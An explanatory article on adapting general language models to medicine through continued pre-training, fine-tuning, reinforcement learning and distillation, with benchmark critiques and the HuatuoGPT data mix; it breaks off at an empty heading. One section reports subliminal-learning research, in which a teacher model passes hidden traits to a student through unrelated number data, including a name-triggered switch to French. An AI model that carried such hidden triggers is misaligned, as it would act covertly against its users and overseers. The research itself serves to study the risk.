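# Adapting General Language Models to Medicine with Clinical and Distilled Data, and the Risk of Model Collapse

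## How a general language model is turned into a medical one

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies and research groups train general models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Alibaba's Qwen, on text about almost everything, including some medicine. Most medical chat models begin as one of these general models, called the starting model, and then undergo further training on medical material. Researchers call this further training domain adaptation. It changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each word is in a given context, but does not add a medical database or a set of clinical rules.

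General models already answer medical questions, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* that ChatGPT was weak in Chinese medicine and did not behave like a doctor. They also wanted a model that users could run privately, so that medical data stayed on local machines. They therefore built HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model named after the ancient physician Hua Tuo.

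### Predicting the next word

Training starts from existing text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the word that actually follows. For a text of $T$ words $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is the average penalty:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

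Take the phrase "the patient complained of abdominal pain". If the model gave "pain" a probability of 0.5 after "abdominal", the penalty for that word is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.61. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. (Strictly, models handle tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

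Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the average loss $L$ in a form that is easier to interpret. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short clinical note probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words at each step. If medical training raises all four probabilities to 0.5, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means the model predicts that kind of text better. It doesn't measure whether the text is true, since a model can predict a popular medical myth word for word.

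A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given the prompt "I have a stomachache", it may well produce a plausible continuation, such as "so I stayed home from school" or a second complaint in the style of a forum post, instead of a reply.

### The stages of adaptation

**Continued pre-training** trains the model on more raw text, now from medicine, using the same loss as the original pre-training. *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drew this text from encyclopedias, books, research literature and the web, and described the purpose of the stage as injecting specialised knowledge. For the stomachache, the model could learn to associate pain that moves from the navel to the lower right of the belly with appendicitis, and black stools with a bleeding ulcer. Its probabilities shift towards the vocabulary and facts of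 medicine, but it still continues text and has not been trained to answer questions.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) supplies that. The data are now pairs, a prompt $q$ and a reference answer $o$, and the model learns to reproduce the answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

This is still next-word prediction, but the model is trained to predict only the words of the answer. It therefore learns how the answers respond to a patient as well as what they say. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with the stomachache example. ChatGPT's reply expresses sympathy, declines to diagnose, and lists rest, a warm compress, over-the-counter drugs and a visit to the doctor if things get worse. The doctor in their example instead asks where the pain is, how bad it is and how long it has lasted. After two more rounds of questions, about vomiting and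 last night's dinner, the doctor suggests acute gastroenteritis. A student model trained on the first kind of answer learns to give advice, while one trained on the second learns to ask questions. The second model would also learn doctors' mistakes, such as the one in this example, where the patient reports eating crayfish but the doctor's diagnosis blames snail noodles.

**Reinforcement learning** (RL) drops the reference answer. The model writes its own replies to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Say the model writes four replies to "I have a stomachache" and they score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, so a typical method raises the probability of the words in the fourth reply and lowers that of the words in the other three. If the only reply that asked a question was the fourth, the habit of asking spreads. In general form,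 training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(q,o)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model as a generator of answers, $r$ is the score, and the last term is an optional penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those it had before RL, $\pi_0$. In the first HuatuoGPT, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 and let RL alter only the last two layers of the network.

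The results of RL depend on how the model's replies are scored. A verifiable reward compares the model's answer with a known correct one, which works for an exam case that ends in "what is the diagnosis?" but not for a bare complaint with no correct reply. For such complaints, developers use either a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that another model checks the reply against, or a separate reward model that outputs a single number. RL also depends on the model's existing habits. If none of its replies contains a question, no scoring scheme can favour questions. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cold-start problem, and it is the usual reason for placing SFT first.

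The HuatuoGPT models combine these stages in different ways. The first model, from May 2023, went through SFT on a mixture of ChatGPT's and doctors' answers, then RL. HuatuoGPT-II, from November 2023, merged continued pre-training and SFT into a single stage. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, December 2024) used exam questions with checkable answers, first for SFT on worked reasoning and then for RL. HuatuoGPT-3, from October 2026, adapts the model by RL alone, with another model's answers as temporary guidance.

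### Where the training text comes from

Medical literature, such as journal abstracts, textbooks and encyclopedias, is the most plentiful source of training data. It is written by experts and much of it is public, but it is meant for other professionals. A textbook chapter on abdominal pain doesn't show how a frightened patient might describe the pain and leave out an important detail. Exam questions are fewer, but they come with official answers, which makes them useful for both reinforcement learning and testing.

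Real consultations, mostly from online services, show doctors asking follow-up questions and committing to a diagnosis, which the literature lacks. But doctors are busy, and Zhang and colleagues found their replies terse, informal and sometimes incoherent. They used a language model to polish the replies before training, so even the "real" part of a training set can be partly generated text.

Hospital records (admission notes, test reports, discharge summaries) come closest to medical practice because they follow actual patients through tests and treatment to an outcome. They are also the hardest data to get. Names, dates and places can appear anywhere in a free-text note, so a hospital cannot anonymise the note just by deleting certain fields. Patients have seldom agreed to let their notes be used to train a chat model. Even MIMIC, the best-known research collection, which comes from a Boston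 hospital, requires each user to complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data. Restricted data also make testing harder. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, criticised an earlier test suite, MedHELM, because its proprietary datasets keep others from repeating its results.

Generated text avoids most of these problems. A developer can ask a strong general model, the teacher, for answers or whole dialogues about any disease, in any format, and train a smaller student model on the output. This is called distillation. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, call it black-box distillation when it uses only the teacher's outputs, not its inner workings. The training data for HuatuoGPT-II includes GPT-4's answers to 142,000 questions from real patients.

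Generated text may leave out the tail of a distribution, meaning its rare cases. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 patients with a stomachache have a blocked artery to the intestine, which can kill within days. A teacher that reproduces this rate perfectly and writes 200 cases will omit the condition entirely with probability $0.997^{200}$, or about 55%. If the condition is missing, a student trained on those cases can't learn about it from them. The omission is even more likely if the teacher also generates typical cases too often. The concern is greater when students become teachers in turn, because repeated training of this kind can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of diversity and accuracy.

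Perplexity is a poor way to detect that a model has become worse at rare cases. If 1,000 records of equal length each have an average loss of 1, and the loss on the three rare ones rises to 5, overall perplexity rises only from 2.72 to 2.75.

### Exams and rubrics

Developers measure medical ability mainly in two ways, with multiple-choice exams and with conversations that a grader scores against a rubric.

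Developers of medical models make heavy use of the training portions of two exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which draws on licensing exams and mock tests from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The name usually refers to the 12,723 American questions, which have four options and average 117 tokens, often including a full description of a patient. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a far larger collection of 193,155 questions in the style of Indian postgraduate entrance exams. These questions average only 13 tokens, and many test a single fact.

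MedQA has become too easy to separate strong models. The best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 got 36.7% of the American questions right; by late 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96%. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* to be harder. They collected 37,543 questions, including some from the board exams of 17 American specialties, and discarded any that one of their weaker test models answered correctly four times out of four. They also filtered questions by how well human candidates had done on them. Language models then reworded the remaining questions to make memorised answers less useful, and licensed physicians checked the results. The final set has 4,460 questions. The text-only ones offer ten options, so guessing scores 10%, compared with 25% on MedQA. Scores on this set are rising too, and in the comparison that Chen and colleagues published with HuatuoGPT-3,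 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.0 on the text questions.

An exam score is objective and easy to obtain, and it covers a lot of medicine. It is good evidence that a model can pick the right conclusion from a complete case. But a doctor must first find out the facts of the case, which exam questions already provide. A patient who types "I have a stomachache" gives no age, temperature or answer options. The options also help a model because it can guess among them without sound reasoning, as Chen and colleagues noted when they rewrote exam questions as open-ended ones for HuatuoGPT-o1. Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options affects some models' answers. And because MedQA's questions were freely available online, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

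HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests open-ended replies. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the realistic conversations came from language models and from people trying to make models fail, rather than from real consultations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. An invented rubric for the stomachache might give 8 points for asking where the pain is and how long it has lasted, 5 for naming the signs that call for urgent care, and −6 for recommending antibiotics without evidence of infection. ChatGPT's list of advice would earn 5 of 13 points, or 38%, and the doctor's three short questions would earn 8 of 13, or 62%. A long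 reply that asked those questions and also named the urgent signs would get full marks.

That last case shows a weakness, since length alone gives a reply more chances to satisfy a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases, adjusts the score for length. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT about clinicians' work, covering advice on care, documentation and medical research. OpenAI chose the cases partly because its own current models found them difficult, which puts those models at some disadvantage against others. The newer set does seem to distinguish between models better. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on both sets, then kept HealthBench Professional and dropped the original because the models' scores on it were too close together.

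Rubric scores can measure things that exams cannot, such as whether a reply asks for missing information or recognises an emergency, but they are less objective. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria without a stated rationale or a formal link to the strength of medical evidence. Scores also depend on which language model does the grading. In *MeditronFO* (2026), replacing OpenAI's usual grader, GPT-4.1, with Google's Gemma-4-31B lowered scores on one part of HealthBench by 6.4 points and raised them on others, so no single correction makes the two sets of results comparable. Gemma agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). A gap of two or three points between models is meaningful only under the same grader, and even then it depends on judgements about which doctors often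 disagree.

Neither format measures what happens to patients. That requires trials and other prospective studies, and researchers have run few. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of the 835 publications on medical question answering, nine used such a design.

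## Distilling medical training data from a general model

Companies that sell access to strong general models usually return only text, so distillation from these models is black-box. The developer trains the student with ordinary SFT, using the teacher's answers as the reference answers. Yang and colleagues contrast this with white-box distillation, in which the developer can train the student to match the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, or even its intermediate calculations.

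### The target of training

Write $p_T(o)$ for the probability that the teacher gives answer $o$ to a question $q$. It depends on two choices by the developer. One is the set of instructions that accompanies the question, such as "reply like a kind and experienced doctor". The other is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the teacher departs from its most likely words. The developer samples many answers, and SFT lowers the student's average penalty on them. Over a large sample this average approaches

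$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(o\mid q)\big] = H(p_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

with

$$H(p_T) = -\sum_o p_T(o)\log p_T(o), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_\theta) = \sum_o p_T(o)\log\frac{p_T(o)}{p_\theta(o\mid q)}$$

(This follows from writing $-\log p_\theta$ as $-\log p_T + \log(p_T/p_\theta)$ and averaging each part.) The entropy $H(p_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are. It doesn't depend on $\theta$, which is all that training changes, so SFT can reduce the loss only by reducing the other term, the forward KL divergence from the teacher to the student. That term is zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does.

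The best possible student is therefore a copy of the teacher under those instructions and at that temperature. Nothing in the formula depends on real patients. Suppose 60% of patients who message a clinic with a certain complaint have gastroenteritis, but the teacher diagnoses it 80% of the time. A perfect student will also make that diagnosis 80% of the time, and training a student on more of the teacher's answers will bring its rate closer to 80% rather than 60%.

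The formula also gives little weight to rare answers. Suppose the teacher's remaining answers are appendicitis (19%) and a blocked intestinal artery (1%). A student that gives gastroenteritis 70%, appendicitis 29% and the blocked artery 1% has a divergence of 0.026. A second student matches the teacher on gastroenteritis but cuts the blocked artery from 1% to 0.1%, and its divergence is 0.014. The second student counts as the better copy by this measure, even though it has almost lost the most dangerous diagnosis.

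Temperature can shrink the tail before the student's training begins. At temperature $\tau$, each next-word probability $p_i$ becomes proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$. If the diagnosis depended on a single word, a temperature of 0.7 would change the teacher's probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1% to 88.5%, 11.3% and 0.17%.

The teacher's instructions matter because they shape its responses but are left out of the student's training data. A developer can tell the teacher to be kind and get a student that is kind by default. But if the instructions contain facts that the student won't have, such as the correct diagnosis, the student learns to write as though it had been given them.

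### The main recipes

**Self-instruct** starts from a few tasks that people have written and has a model invent the rest. *Self-Instruct* (2022), which gave the recipe its name, used 175 seed tasks. In the medical version by Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaCare*, the procedure went like this:

1. A clinician wrote 167 seed tasks, varying the topic, the format, the difficulty and the kind of person asking (a patient or a pharmacy student, for instance).
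2. GPT-4 received three of these at random and wrote twelve new tasks, over and over.
3. A program discarded any task whose wording was too similar to another's, with a Rouge-L score (a measure of shared word sequences) above 0.7.
4. ChatGPT answered the tasks that remained, which produced 52,000 pairs.
5. The team trained LLaMA, Meta's family of open general models, on the pairs.

A clinician then checked 50 of the answers and judged 49 correct. This is reassuring, but with so small a sample the error rate could be as high as 11%, or roughly 5,500 wrong answers in the full set. The similarity filter compares only wording, so two differently phrased questions about the same typical heart attack both pass. The range of diseases therefore depends on the seeds and on GPT-4. That range probably matters a good deal, since *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) compared medical training sets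 of equal size and found that the more diverse ones gave better performance.

**Grounded generation** gives the teacher a source of facts. An early example is BenTsao, a Chinese model from the Harbin Institute of Technology that was first named HuaTuo but is unrelated to HuatuoGPT. In *HuaTuo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled entries from CMeKG, a Chinese medical knowledge graph, or database of linked facts about diseases, drugs and symptoms. The entry for liver cancer, for example, lists drugs, risk factors and tests. An OpenAI model turned the entries into more than 8,000 questions and answers, and the team trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on them. Five annotators with medical backgrounds rated the replies from 1 to 3. BenTsao scored 2.12 for usability, against 1.21 for plain LLaMA and 2.05 for Alpaca, a LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained on generated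 general tasks. BenTsao scored 2.88 for safety, slightly below LLaMA's 2.93, but LLaMA's replies were safe mostly because they contained so little information.

A teacher model grounded in a medical database can repeat the database's errors. Wang and colleagues print an example entry for metformin, a common diabetes drug. The entry also classes metformin as an anti-tuberculosis drug and lists isoniazid, which treats tuberculosis, among the ingredients. It seems to have merged two products. A teacher that followed this entry would write a false answer, and a reader who knew the data came from a medical database might be less likely to check it.

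**Rewriting** starts from real text and changes its form. *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023) lists an early example, Clinical Camel, whose developers turned MedQA questions and clinical review articles into dialogues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used rewriting to polish doctors' replies for the first HuatuoGPT, but they also used wholly generated dialogues in which one ChatGPT played the doctor and another the patient. HuatuoGPT-II later rewrote an entire medical corpus. Rewriting keeps the choice of cases close to reality because the cases come from real patients, but the teacher model can still add or drop details while rewriting.

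Some developers doubted generated dialogues from the beginning. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *ChatDoctor* that patients describe symptoms casually and that synthetic versions would be too specific and too alike. They used 52,000 generated items from the Alpaca project only to teach LLaMA basic conversation, then trained it on 100,000 real exchanges from an online consultation site, so ChatDoctor is only partly a distilled model. Its replies were slightly closer to those of real physicians than ChatGPT's were, with an average similarity score of 0.845 against 0.841, but this difference is weak evidence of better advice.

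**Copying reasoning traces**, the steps a model writes before its answer, has become an important method as models have improved at working through problems in writing. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a standard version. The teacher, a large Chinese model called DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied two traces for each of 10,178 MedQA training questions at a temperature of 0.7. The team kept traces that reached the right answer. When the teacher couldn't produce enough of them, the team showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that. The student, Qwen3-8B, then learned to write the traces from the questions alone.

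Other teams have given the teacher a larger role. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter teacher receives each patient's true diagnosis before it writes a trace, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student trains on the result. The teacher sometimes mentions that it was given the answer, so a filter deletes those mentions from one of the two training sets, but the answer still influenced the rest of the trace. In *MedThink* (2026), the teacher first supplies filtered medical knowledge, then finds errors in the student's reasoning and writes corrections, so the second batch of data addresses mistakes the student actually makes.

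### What a single round can lose

In a single round of distillation, one fixed teacher trains one student, and some losses shrink with more data. In the earlier example of the blocked artery, a teacher that generates 2,000 cases instead of 200 has a 0.25% chance of omitting the condition, down from 55%. More data doesn't correct a factual error the teacher has learned, but the error doesn't grow either, provided each new student learns from the original teacher. Losses compound, as in model collapse, only over repeated rounds in which each student's output trains the next model.

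#### Style without knowledge

The best-known early warning about distillation concerned a single round of training on another model's output. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

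However, on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. After training, LLaMA wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expertise had trouble telling confident wrong answers from confident right ones.

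Broad imitation had failed, but the same LLaMA model rose from 17 to 22 when Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it to imitate only the tested skill, using about 6,000 generated examples in the style of Natural Questions. They argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use that knowledge.

AlpaCare fits this account. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, gave its answers to real patients' questions an average score of 53.6, more than twice Alpaca's 24.4. On MedQA, AlpaCare scored 35.5% and Alpaca 35.7%. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote AlpaCare's training answers, so its scores may have been biased towards a familiar style. Human graders also preferred AlpaCare to earlier medical models, but by 49 points on helpfulness and only 12 on correctness.

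Copied reasoning traces have since produced larger gains on exams. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's MedQA accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% when the model answered each question 64 times and the most frequent answer counted. That is hardly a false promise. The details still support the idea that training draws out existing knowledge. The student moved from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the right option had already been its second most frequent answer. There were 48 questions on which the untrained student never once chose the right option, and training rescued only seven of those. (It also lost 40 questions that it had previously got right.)

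#### Errors, copied and new

A student can repeat a teacher's error, such as the confusion about metformin, if the error appears in its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that a student can also make many errors that its teacher does not. They split the models' written reasoning into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge the factual accuracy of each step separately. The share of steps containing an error rose from 30.6% to 50.3% after distillation for the student, Qwen3-8B, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

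In one example, both the original and distilled versions of the student chose the right option. The original also explained the rejected option correctly, but the distilled version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Such errors may arise because SFT trains the student to write sentences that resemble the teacher's, and a student that lacks the physiological knowledge may assign nearly the same probability to a false sentence as to the true one. The original model wrote more plainly, so it perhaps had fewer occasions to make such claims.

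One language model's verdicts are weak evidence, so two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The first found that errors rose from 22.8% to 35.8% of steps after distillation, and the second from 23.7% to 36.6%. They put the teacher's error rate at 4.4% and 8.3%, respectively. The experts agreed on 81.6% of labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both found a rise of about 13 points. The result is somewhat less stark because a single false claim makes a whole step count as wrong, and the distilled student writes fewer steps, averaging 7.0 instead of 8.8. By Kimi's rates, faulty steps per answer rose from 2.7 to about 3.5.

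The same thing happened with most of the other students, though the size of the effect varied:

| Student | Answer accuracy on MedQA, before → after | Steps with an error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% → 84.1% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

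The accuracy figures come from different procedures, some with a single answer per question, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The larger Qwen students lost less, which fits the idea that a student errs when it lacks the knowledge behind the style. Mistral-7B is the exception because it started with so little knowledge that the traces improved both its answers and its reasoning.

Keeping only traces with correct answers, a common and simple form of quality control, does not solve the problem. Among the questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, the reasoning error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The distilled student also showed no obvious warning signs. It used cautious words about as often as before, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. On MedMCQA, the Indian exam collection, accuracy did not improve (59.6% before, 59.4% after),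 but the reasoning error rate rose by 17 points.

Traces from a teacher that had been given the answer caused a disproportionate share of the added errors. They made up only 4.3% of the training data, but when Jiang and colleagues removed them, the increase in errors on a set of 500 questions fell from 16.0 points to 11.8. This is a reason for caution about recipes that show the teacher every diagnosis, although those recipes use other models and diseases and may behave differently.

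#### Narrower answers and stereotyped patients

Generated data can be less varied than real text because the temperature was low, the teacher model's style is uniform, or a filter kept only one kind of answer. Gudibande and colleagues measured this narrowing in their imitation experiments, where the tone was almost always authoritative. A doctor who is unsure usually says so, and a student model trained on uniformly confident answers has few examples of how to do that.

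Distillation can narrow a model's style without narrowing its content. In the MedQA experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the student before distillation chose the right option in 71.4% of its individual attempts, and its majority vote was right on 74.7% of questions. These figures are close, and they would be equal if the student gave the same answer to a question every time. After distillation they were 76.2% and 84.1%. The wider gap suggests that the student's answers to a given question had become more varied, even though its teacher sampled at a temperature below 1. Tests of whether SFT on generated answers narrows a model therefore need to measure the kind of output that matters, because an exam with four options can't show whether a model has stopped mentioning rare diseases.

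When the teacher writes the patient cases as well as the answers, narrowing also affects which patients appear in the data. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write patient vignettes for a range of diagnoses and compared the patients' demographics with real prevalence in the United States. GPT-4 exaggerated the real differences between groups and produced stereotyped cases. The study didn't train a student on the vignettes, but nothing in the forward KL target would correct these distortions in a student.

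Such a distortion could affect diagnosis. Suppose 30% of the people with some disease are women, but only 5% of the patients in a teacher's vignettes are. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a woman's risk would be 0.43 times a man's. A student that learned the vignettes' proportions would estimate it at 0.05 times, about an eighth of the true ratio. A clinician who reviewed the vignettes one at a time, as in the check of 50 AlpaCare answers, would have no way to notice the error, because each vignette could be medically correct.

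#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through text unrelated to that trait, and named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats, then asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. The student trains on these sequences without the instruction, and when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before.

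There is a mathematical reason to expect this when the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation: training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version is short. Let both models start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

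$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the prompts are about, the student never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves partly in the same direction. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because $\delta$ then has no particular meaning for the student.

Early experiments were consistent with this limit. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, when the OLMo teacher preferred cats, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0%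 without training.

Tang and colleagues have since shown that transfer can also occur between unrelated models, though the effect is usually tiny. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small research models that come in versions with different starting parameters and training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students trained on numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer was more consistent when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities rather than its text, and same-model pairs had no steady advantage in those tests. A developer who has only GPT-4's text can't train on its probabilities.

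The effect is fragile even between closely related models. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters of a Qwen model. Transfer also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it. The untrained rate was 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

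How the data carries the signal may determine whether developers can remove it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal lies mostly in a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. In Pythia, however, sequences that kept only the frequency of each number still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer.

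Dubiński and colleagues found that traits more consequential for a medical model than a fondness for owls can also pass between copies of the same model. They trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on this teacher's number sequences then replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name. In another test, training a student on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

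None of these experiments involved a medical trait. Medical projects usually use a closed model such as GPT-4 as the teacher and an open model as the student, a pairing that does not meet the conditions for strong transfer. The risk is greater when a group fine-tunes an open model, has it write training data, and trains a fresh copy of the same model on that data. By analogy with the French replies, a tendency to treat women's symptoms differently could pass to the new copy even if the group deleted every mention of women from the data.

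## Adding doctors' own answers: the first HuatuoGPT

A model trained only on ChatGPT's answers picks up ChatGPT's habits, including giving advice before finding out what is wrong. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this in the first HuatuoGPT by adding text from real doctors. ChatDoctor had already mixed the two sources in English, and DoctorGLM had done so in Chinese, but HuatuoGPT combined more kinds of data than either and followed SFT with RL. Its successors reused parts of this method.

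The reasons for the mixture changed during the year. In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, Zhang and colleagues objected to ChatGPT's faults, such as refusing to diagnose or prescribe and tending to make things up. In the abstract of the version they presented in December at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, they made a new argument, that purely distilled data "might cause 'model collapse'". They cited work by Shumailov and colleagues on models trained on generated data, and added that collapse would limit how well a medical model generalises. If they are right, doctors' text protects a model against losing diversity and accuracy, as well as teaching it to ask questions.

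### Four kinds of training data

The SFT data contain 226,042 medical items, and 58% of them came from ChatGPT.

| Source | Single questions with answers | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61,400 | 68,888 |
| Doctors | 69,768 | 25,986 |

Zhang and colleagues also added general Chinese instructions and conversations, mostly produced by OpenAI's models, which raised the overall share of generated text further.

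The 61,400 distilled instructions came from a variant of self-instruct. ChatGPT generated tasks for particular roles, such as a respiratory physician, and then answered them as an experienced and gentle clinician. It was also told to ask the patient questions when information was missing.

In the distilled dialogues, ChatGPT played both the patient and the doctor. The patient ChatGPT received a real patient's case and was told to open with a short, simple question and to say goodbye when the consultation seemed complete. The doctor ChatGPT didn't see the case and could get the symptoms only by talking to the patient, but it did receive the real doctor's final diagnosis as a possible conclusion.

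That hint may have distorted the dialogues. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a patient reports a rash after three days of fever. ChatGPT, playing the doctor, immediately suggests roseola, an infection of young children, without asking the patient's age. The symptoms fit roseola well, so ChatGPT might have suggested it without the hint. But a student model trained on thousands of such dialogues could learn to name a disease before it has enough information.

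The doctors' single answers come from Huatuo-26M, a collection of 26.5 million Chinese question-and-answer pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues took 96% of the pairs from one consultation website, where patients post questions and doctors reply, and the rest from encyclopedias and medical databases (*Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset*, 2023). Many of the website's questions concern pregnancy, newborns and children, and its users are not representative of patients in general.

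The doctors' dialogues come from a collection that He, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MedDialog*. Its Chinese part contains 1.1 million consultations held on haodf.com between 2010 and 2020, covering 172 specialties. The consultations average only about three and a half messages each.

An example from MedDialog shows a strength and a weakness of such data. A parent asks about a baby's red, itchy eyes. The doctor says the photograph isn't very clear, asks whether the baby rubs its eyes, and diagnoses inflamed eyelids. When the parent adds that the baby has drunk little milk since birth and has dry lips, the doctor says only that the eyes are inflamed and prescribes an ointment containing a steroid. The doctor gives a diagnosis and a treatment, which ChatGPT often refused to do, but doesn't address a possible feeding problem.

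Zhang and colleagues had a language model polish the doctors' terse replies, with different instructions for dialogues and single answers. For dialogues, they told it to add information while keeping the diagnosis and the order of the conversation, and to turn the doctor into a medical language model with no hospital or personal details. For single answers, they gave it the patient's question, with the doctor's reply as a reference, and asked it to write a longer and kinder reply of its own. They did not tell it to keep the doctor's advice in these replies.

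After this polishing, the patients' problems and most of the diagnoses are still real, but a language model supplied much of the wording and some of the detail. Only the 25,986 dialogues, 11% of the medical items, preserve the order in which a real doctor asked questions.

### Mixed feedback

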